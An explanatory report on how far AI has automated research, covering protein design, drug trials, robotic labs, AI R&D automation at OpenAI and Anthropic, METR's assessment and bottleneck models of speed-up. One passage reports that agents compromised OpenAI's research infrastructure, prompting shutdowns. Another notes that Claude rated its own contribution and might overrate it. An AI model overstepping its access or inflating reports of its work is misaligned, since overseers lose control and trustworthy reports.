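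GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' three-dimensional shapes. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences, the chains of building blocks that should fold into those shapes, and selected the most promising candidates. A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 of them. Of these, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

An 11% success rate is useful in protein design because a laboratory can test dozens of designs and keep the ones that work. If every design had an independent 10.9% chance, testing 20 would give a 1 − 0.891²⁰ ≈ 90% chance of at least one success. But oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 successes were on one target, IL-17A, and only one was on another, TrkA. If Onava tested about the same number of designs for each of the five targets, a laboratory would need about seven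 designs for a 90% chance of a binder to IL-17A, but about 150 for TrkA.

The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported a higher rate of 19%. The two figures come from separate experiments, so they don't show which model is better. Specialised models also filtered GPT-6.2's designs, and its 10.9% rate would probably have been lower without that filtering.

Redesigning existing proteins worked much better. OpenAI's models rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, small relatives of antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound to the target. They also redesigned segments of five antibodies already used as treatments, and 179 of 272 versions (66%) still bound. These tasks are easier because the starting protein already works.

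On MotifBench, a computer benchmark for designing proteins around a fixed structural feature, OpenAI's best internal model succeeded on 43.7% of designs, compared with 27.8% for the specialised model RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. The results suggest that general models are catching up with specialised ones, at least in computer tests, but the models may have memorised parts of some of the benchmarks. General models are also still weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence.

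A protein that binds to its target is also a long way from being a drug. It has to avoid binding to other proteins, remain stable, have the right effect in the body and not harm the patient, and each of these needs its own tests.

### From a candidate to a medicine

Rentosertib shows how long those tests take. Insilico Medicine, which uses generative AI to find drugs, developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received it in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test that usually comes before approval. The company calls this the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI.

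The phase III trial of rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis will recruit 320 patients at 47 hospitals in China, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). One aim is to see whether the benefits in an earlier, smaller trial last longer and extend to more people. Some patients will receive rentosertib and others a placebo for 52 weeks, without the patients or their doctors knowing which. The researchers will then compare how quickly the two groups lose forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath.

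The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. AI might help find suitable patients or write the application, but it can't shorten the 52 weeks of treatment. The trial also still needs a placebo group, even though AI found the drug. The trial could still fail, and then patients would have gained nothing from the faster early stages.

### Closing the loop with robots

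In a self-driving laboratory, software picks each experiment and robots run it, with no person between the hypothesis and the result. Adam, a robot that studied yeast, followed the same kind of cycle long before language models existed.

The software needs a rule for choosing the next experiment. A common one is to pick the experiment x with the highest value of

μ(x) + κσ(x),

where μ(x) is the predicted result, σ(x) is how uncertain the prediction is, and κ sets how much the laboratory values exploring. Suppose a chemist wants a high yield. One recipe has a predicted yield of 60% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 50% with an uncertainty of 15. If κ is 1, the scores are 62 and 65, so the robot tries the second recipe. If the yield turns out to be low, the uncertainty around similar recipes shrinks and the software moves on to something else.

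Chemistry and materials science have gone furthest in using AI for laboratory work. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* describes two chemistry systems based on language models. Coscientist, which is unrelated to Google's Co-Scientist, plans experiments and runs code, and ChemCrow works out how to make molecules. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, does more of the physical work. It proposes a recipe for an inorganic powder, and robots mix and heat the ingredients. An X-ray instrument then measures the product, and software works out what it contains. If the product contains too little of the intended compound, A-Lab tries another recipe.

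In 2023 the builders of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the X-ray data by hand and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. In many cases, they argued, the software had mistaken a known compound for a new one. A-Lab had automated the full cycle of experiments, but its check on the results was unreliable, and running such a laboratory faster might simply produce wrong answers faster.

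Most biology laboratories are much harder to automate than a furnace. Robots are good at repeating a movement thousands of times, such as transferring liquid between plates, but less good at procedures that change from week to week. Somebody has to load the materials, clear jams, and notice when cells look unhealthy. Experienced scientists often know how to do these things but haven't written them down, so a model can't learn them from papers.

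Robin ran into several of these limits. It suggested feeding the eye cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads instead because those were available. Its experimental outlines weren't detailed enough for someone to follow exactly. It also depended on experts to write good instructions for its data analysis. Each of these problems looks fixable, especially with newer models, but together they mean that connecting Robin to a robot would not have been enough.

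### Judging what will work

The slower and more expensive an experiment is, the more it matters to choose the right one. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict scientific advances. They turned 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026, in eight disciplines, into 17,429 questions. They then evaluated six models on advances that came after each model's training data ended.

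The models were good at recognising how an advance might happen. GPT-5.4 picked the successful approach from four options 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it was right only 49% of the time when asked whether an advance would happen at all. The best of the six models reached 53% on that question, below the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no".

One of the questions was whether, by December 2025, researchers would show that a new type of opioid drug could boost the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 predicted they would not, and separately predicted that the result would come out in November 2029, but it came out in December 2025. On average, the model's predicted dates were nine and a half months too late.

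There are three reasons to be cautious about the yes-or-no scores. GPT-5.4 did about as badly on advances from before its training data ended, even though it could have seen those papers. Some questions differed from the real finding only in a detail, so the test may partly measure whether a model can spot small changes in wording. And predicting whether somebody will publish a result by a certain month is different from judging whether an experiment would work, since a good experiment may not interest anyone.

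The open-ended questions are probably more relevant to a laboratory. GPT-5.4 had to propose a way to achieve each advance, and a grading model gave its proposals an average of only 3.3 out of 10 for how closely they matched the approach that succeeded. Other approaches might also have worked, but the result fits the pattern in the drug studies, where AI produced plenty of plausible ideas and people still had to decide which to test. All six models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so today's best systems may do better.

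AI models are also still unreliable, which is a separate problem from poor judgement. A more recent test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. The questions were developed from ones that some model had already got wrong, so error rates on ordinary work should be lower.

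Small error rates add up over a long experiment. If an experiment has 50 steps and a system gets each one right 97% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all 50 right only about 22% of the time (0.97⁵⁰). Checks along the way help a lot because they let the system notice a mistake and try again, but many laboratory mistakes only show up at the end.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. A model that can solve a research-level physics problem could still misread a dial. This is a particular concern for laboratory work, where people constantly rely on sight, whether to examine microscope images or to check the level of liquid in a tube.

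### Who does what, stage by stage

Nobody has published a measure of how many laboratory hours AI has taken over. In experimental biology the share is probably well below half, because people did all the bench work even in a showcase project like Robin, and most laboratories automate less than Robin did. In computational research the share may be much closer to half.

The table gives a rough judgement of what the best systems can do in practice, not what the average laboratory does. "AI" means a system can do most of the stage itself, "assisted" means people and AI share it, and "person" means people still do nearly all of it.

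| Stage | Computational research | Cell and molecular biology | Chemistry and materials | Clinical trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Assisted | Person | Person | Person |
| Hypothesis | AI | AI, with experts selecting | Assisted | Assisted |
| Design | AI | Assisted | AI for routine recipes | Assisted |
| Execution | AI | Person, apart from routine robot work | AI for a few standard procedures | Person |
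| Analysis | AI | Assisted | Assisted | Assisted |
| Checking | Assisted | Person | Person | Person |
| Communication | AI | Assisted | Assisted | Assisted |

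## How far has AI research itself been automated?

Far fewer people work in AI research and development than in biology or chemistry, but progress in it spreads to every other field. A better way to train language models, for example, improves the agents that search for drugs, prove theorems and analyse data. It also gives AI researchers better tools for their next project, which is how recursive self-improvement would begin. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes a joint statement that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

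Most AI research, like other computational research, needs no robots. But testing an idea on a large model requires scarce, expensive chips, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a larger one.

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have measured their own staff and systems. They know far more than outsiders about their own work, but they also gain from looking advanced. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic published one set of unaudited figures days after filing to go public.

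### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would still work under human supervision.

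At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000 worth. Until June, the agents together ran for fewer hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

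Running time measures how much people use agents rather than how much human work the agents replace, so it doesn't show that AI does three quarters of the research. An agent might spend an hour on something a person would finish in ten minutes, or the reverse, and several agents might attempt the same job.

OpenAI's data on individual tasks are more informative. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and agents may well do worse on those. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, though the count doesn't distinguish minor corrections from interventions that saved the whole project.

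OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August output had grown in every phase, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs.

Researchers have also been asking each other for less help. Posts have declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team stopped holding office hours. This evidence is indirect, but researchers are unlikely to have asked fewer questions just to look productive or to improve a statistic about AI.

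The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, so the increase isn't entirely due to agents. The company doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with these numbers, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

The agents also caused some delays. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model further because of possible critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59%, but researchers' increased use of other models made up for about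 85% of the drop. The restrictions may still have slowed the research if experiments on other models were less valuable.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) cited a securities filing showing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

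More code doesn't necessarily mean more research. AI may write longer programs than a person would for the same purpose. Because AI is fast, people also take on tasks that weren't previously worth doing, according to METR (2026), an evaluation group that surveyed people about their use of AI. An engineer who now makes ten charts instead of one has produced ten times as much, but the nine extra charts may be worth very little.

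Anthropic's June figures also include two measures of Claude's ability. Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, while the then-unreleased Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. AI does best on tasks like this one, where the result can be verified and there is a single number to improve. The speedup doesn't mean Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster, since engineers have presumably already optimised the code that matters most.

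In September, Anthropic tried to measure how much of its AI R&D work Claude was leading. For its automation index, it had Claude rate a sample of tasks on a six-level autonomy scale. By this measure, Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work Claude led, and none of it was fully autonomous.

The obvious weakness is that Claude was rating itself. It might overrate its own contribution or miss people's contributions in unrecorded meetings. A constant bias would make the 26% wrong but wouldn't explain the rise since February. But the bias may not have been constant, because a newer model or longer and more polished records of its work could raise the ratings.

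Surveying staff isn't obviously a better way to measure automation. In February, Anthropic relied partly on an employee survey to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

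Controlled trials would avoid some of these problems, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) had developers submit tasks and then compared their work with and without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimate of AI's benefit is likely a lower bound.

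Neither the code figures nor the 26% measures the share of the original working hours that AI has taken over. The 26% could underestimate that share, since a person can lead a task while Claude writes all the code. Suppose that coding filled half of researchers' time before AI, as METR (2026) assumes in one of its calculations. If AI now does 90% of that coding, it has taken over 45% of the original hours, and it would need to do only a tenth of the remaining work to pass half. This estimate is rough because the code that people still write is probably the hardest and slowest. But AI has plausibly already automated about half of the research hours at Anthropic, while people still lead most of the projects.

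### METR's outside assessment

METR has also made the most thorough outside check of whether this activity is producing better AI faster, published on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

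The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's best models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| What METR estimated | Pace since October 2025, relative to March 2024 – October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
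| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The figure of 1.4 is hard to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturated, so scores on them can't rise much further.

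The conclusion depends a lot on models that outsiders can't test. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the results from Anthropic's public models alone could instead be explained by steady progress with a single jump when Mythos appeared. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single jump a much worse explanation.

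METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. The last point fits Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April. It linked the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have developed these models without much help from AI, and the scores would still have risen.

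Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. Training compute goes into producing a model, whereas R&D compute goes into testing ideas. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to buy them more R&D compute, because a researcher with ten times as many ideas needs more chips to test them. Tadepalli uses a model in which

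software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is R&D compute. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth in the rate of progress, measured in logarithms. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%.

This objection is reasonable, but it is partly about how to attribute the acceleration. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them more useful, AI was still an indirect cause of the whole acceleration. The distinction matters more for policy, since a limit on R&D compute would slow progress more if Tadepalli is right.

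Readers can't settle the dispute because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to check the 80% figure.

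There are other reasons for caution. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. On the other hand, METR published conclusions that were inconvenient for Anthropic and complained openly about the redactions, although it acknowledged that it could lose access in future as a result.

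The estimate of a doubling has consequences for Anthropic under its own safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met when progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

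Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate only slightly under two, with the true figure possibly above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

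AP (2026) summarised the main finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower. It covers well-specified tasks like those in benchmarks, and METR is unsure how far it applies to messier work. The estimate also doesn't mean that researchers themselves work twice as fast, since Cotra estimates that they would have to work perhaps ten times faster for overall progress to double. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the finding as strong evidence that full automation of AI R&D is closer, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow.

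### Time horizons

METR also publishes a measure of AI's ability, called the time horizon, that doesn't depend on access to a company. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon might take only twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person ten hours.

To calculate it, METR gives a model many tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. A simple version of the curve is

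P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR also reads an 80% horizon off the same curve, which is more useful for deciding what to hand over without checking. A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and b equal to 1 would have an 80% horizon of only two and a half hours. A research manager who gave it a full day's work every morning would get back something wrong about half the time, and wouldn't know in advance on which days.

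METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its tasks in January 2026, puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about eleven hours at the old rate and a hundred hours at the new one. It also forecast that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and companies could no longer scale it up so quickly.

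METR is running short of tasks that are hard enough to test this. The January revision increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. If a model fails only a few of them, the position of the curve depends on those failures, and one badly designed task could change the estimate substantially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

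Longer tasks would help with that, but they would be expensive, since someone has to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one for comparison. They would also leave out a difficulty of research projects, which frequently lack both clear criteria for success and a way for an agent to check its work as it goes. METR's tasks have clear criteria and often allow such checks.

### Choosing what to research

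All of these measures cover work done after someone has decided what is worth doing. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because decisions take few words to write down. A research director might cancel one project and double the budget of another in three sentences, while the agents that carry out the decision write thousands of lines of code. Even if agents did all the planning, it would be a tiny share of their output.

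Choosing a research direction matters more as the rest of the work gets easier. If a team's agents could design and code 2,000 experiments a month but its chips could run only 20 of them at full scale, doubling the number of ideas to 4,000 might barely help, while a better way of choosing the 20 could help a great deal. No tool can check this choice the way a proof checker checks a proof. Small trial runs help, but people learn whether a direction was good only after months of work, and often never find out what the alternatives would have produced.

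METR's assessment suggests that people still matter most in AI research. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" and thought such contributions could come soon. The jump in Claude's success on poorly specified coding tasks also suggests that it is getting better at vague problems.

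The companies may find it hard to tell when AI starts to choose the direction of research. A researcher might ask an agent for five project ideas, take the one it recommends and approve its plan. The records would show that the researcher made the decision, even if they almost always agree with the agent.

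## How much does automating research tasks speed up science?

AI could take over half of all research hours without making science even twice as fast. Speeding up some steps of a project doesn't speed up the others, which soon take up most of the time.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a project takes one year, and AI makes a share p of the work run s times faster. That share now takes p/s of a year, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole project therefore runs faster by a factor of

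1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster a research project can go. Computer engineers call this principle Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. If AI speeds up 90% of the work in a one-year project tenfold, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 years, so it runs about 5.3 times as fast. If AI speeds up only half of the work, the other half still takes six months, so the project can't run more than twice as fast even if AI does its half instantly.

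In the invented cell-biology project described earlier, AI did 360 of the 1,000 hours of work, so it could speed up the project by a factor of at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude to see where AI could speed up discovery. If scientists made full use of current AI, it would replace 27% to 52% of the researcher hours in a new study, with a median of 38%, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). Output would roughly double in statistics and computer science. If AI could do every step that isn't physical, those two fields would produce up to 15 or 16 times as much. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) stresses that these are scenarios, not forecasts. Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) points out.

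A sixteenfold gain is possible under the bottleneck formula only if people still do no more than about 6% of the work. Most of the benefit therefore comes from automating the last few tasks. Raising the automated share from 0% to 50% at most doubles the speed, as does raising it from 90% to 95%.

Hours of work can also be a misleading measure of speed. If a laboratory waits six months for mice to age, the wait involves little work, and automating the paperwork won't shorten it. But the laboratory might use the time it saves to run more projects at once, and so produce more results each year even though each project takes just as long.

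### When cheap work can replace scarce work

The formula assumes that every project needs its steps in fixed proportions, but researchers can often change those proportions. A chemist who used to make ten compounds might instead run a million simulations and make only the best two, replacing some of the scarce laboratory work with cheap computing.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, extra simulations are useless without extra laboratory work. The higher σ is, the more easily one can replace the other. If researchers divide their time in the best possible way, and p is the share of time that the sped-up work took before AI, the overall gain is

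[p·s^(σ−1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ−1)).

Setting σ to 0 gives the bottleneck formula again. As σ approaches 1, the expression approaches s^p. The table shows the gain when AI speeds up half the work.

| Elasticity σ | Gain if AI does its half 10 times faster | Gain if AI does its half instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 5.5 | No limit |

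If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, there is a limit to how much automated work can speed up science, whereas at 1 or above, enough of it can make up for any shortage. Much of the disagreement about how far AI will speed up science is about whether the elasticity for research is below 1.

### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR used this kind of model to interpret Anthropic's report that its staff were each producing eight times as much code as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding, that AI helped with nothing else, that a new line of code was worth as much as an old one, and that researchers divided their time in whatever way produced the most progress. With σ = 1, their overall output would have risen by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

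The overall gain barely depends on σ, because Kwa started from how much code people wrote rather than how fast they wrote it. If σ is 0.5, eight times as much code would be worth writing only if coding had become 23 times faster. Researchers would then spend 17% of their time coding, and the overall gain would be a factor of 2.75. If σ is 3, coding would need to be 4.2 times faster, researchers would spend 95% of their time on it, and the gain would be a factor of 3.07.

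The assumption about the value of the code is much shakier. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which would reduce the gain to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also writes longer programs. In an early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Kwa doubts that length explains most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code when output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level.

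Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush objected that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. In Kwa's formula, that would make researchers only 1.6 times as productive.

Kwa settled on a gain of about 2.5-fold. Anthropic's staff had estimated 4-fold in a survey that March, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions that figure and calls for an outside group to run such surveys. Even a correct figure for researchers would overstate the gain in AI progress, because experiments also need chips. With the 0.55 exponent on labour that Tadepalli also uses, a 2.8-fold gain for researchers makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling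 the pace would take a 3.5-fold gain. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled from all causes combined.

### More code but few more releases

The best evidence on the value of extra code comes from ordinary software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

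Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (finished versions that other people can install).

New apps appeared faster in most of the four large app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. Either the extra apps weren't very good or users hadn't found them yet.

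Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort needed at the next stage, such as reviewing the code. Kwa's calculation is plausible only if this elasticity is at least 0.5. At 0.25, coding would have to become roughly 270 times faster before it made sense to write eight times as much code. The simpler explanation is that much of Anthropic's new code has little value, which supports Rush's objection.

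The comparison is rough, since the two elasticities describe different kinds of work. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because each one might now contain more improvements. Demirer and colleagues couldn't observe software that companies build for their own use, and their data can't cover the strongest models from late 2026. But the gains were large in the first steps and much smaller at the end, as the bottleneck formula predicts.

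### Hypotheses waiting for tests

Scientists report similar gains. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined data on 15 million Google Gemini interactions with a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. For someone who works 40 hours a week, that means doing the same work in about 33 hours, or about 1.2 times as fast.

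Even this modest figure could be too high, because people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may not have become better at estimating. *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (Campus Technology, 2026) reported that scientists also lose some of the time they save to checking AI's work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that scientists using ChatGPT asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests.

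*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. This suggests that coming up with hypotheses has become easier more quickly than testing them has. A backlog can grow even while research speeds up. If a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test eight, and now thinks of forty and tests ten, its backlog grows by thirty a month instead of two. Codreanu told Gamble that discovery still depends on tasks that AI may not yet be very good at.

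Generating more ideas also helps less if nobody can tell which ones are good. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. DeBardeleben's *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that even if AI did all the thinking better and more cheaply than people, four things would still limit science: choosing what to test, access to the physical world, working out what the evidence supports, and institutions that can take responsibility for a decision.

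Better AI would probably also be better at choosing and checking, a point DeBardeleben considers, so some of today's backlogs could shrink as models improve. But reasoning can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. Particle accelerators have limited beam time, and a telescope that was pointed elsewhere during a supernova can't go back and observe it.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse make the most ambitious estimate, starting from how fast research effort grows. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. For AI, they estimated in 2025 that the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold a year and that the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling tenfold a year. Together, these trends would multiply the amount of work AI could do by 25 each year.

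As long as AI does only a small share of the world's research, even rapid growth in its effort adds little to the total. Once AI contributes as much thinking as all human researchers combined, total effort grows almost as fast as AI's does. The decade in "a century in a decade" starts around that point, not today.

More effort doesn't produce proportionally more progress, for two reasons. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. The calculation includes both effects:

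growth rate of technology = α · S^λ · A^(−β),

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. With λ = 0.75, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 68%. With β = 2.4, each doubling of technology cuts the growth that a given effort produces by about 80%.

If effort grows by 4% a year, technology in this model eventually grows at a steady 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. Over a hundred years, that multiplies productivity by about 3.5. To fit the same progress into ten years, technology has to grow ten times as fast. Effort therefore has to rise immediately by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It then has to grow by 40% a year, ten times the usual rate, to keep up as ideas get harder to find. After ten years, effort has increased by a factor of 21.5 × 1.4¹⁰, or roughly 620.

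AI research effort is projected to grow much faster than that. Even in the conservative scenario, where companies can no longer scale up training and AI doesn't speed up its own development, it grows fivefold a year. That is a ten-million-fold increase in a decade, enough for more than 300 years of progress at the current rate.

### Experiments, trials and capital

The calculation so far assumes that research consists only of thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also tests a version in which research effort is C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical work and equipment. The 0.7 is based on labour's share of research spending. If P doesn't grow at all, thinking has to increase about 9,750-fold over the decade instead of 620-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a 10,000-fold increase, still a thousandth of their conservative projection.

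However, this equation assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which means that enough thinking can make up for having almost no laboratories. If the elasticity were 0.5 and the weights stayed the same, infinite thinking with a fixed stock of laboratories would raise effective research effort only 3.3-fold and speed up technology at most 2.5-fold. A tenfold speed-up would require at least 6.5 times as much physical work and equipment, however clever the AI was.

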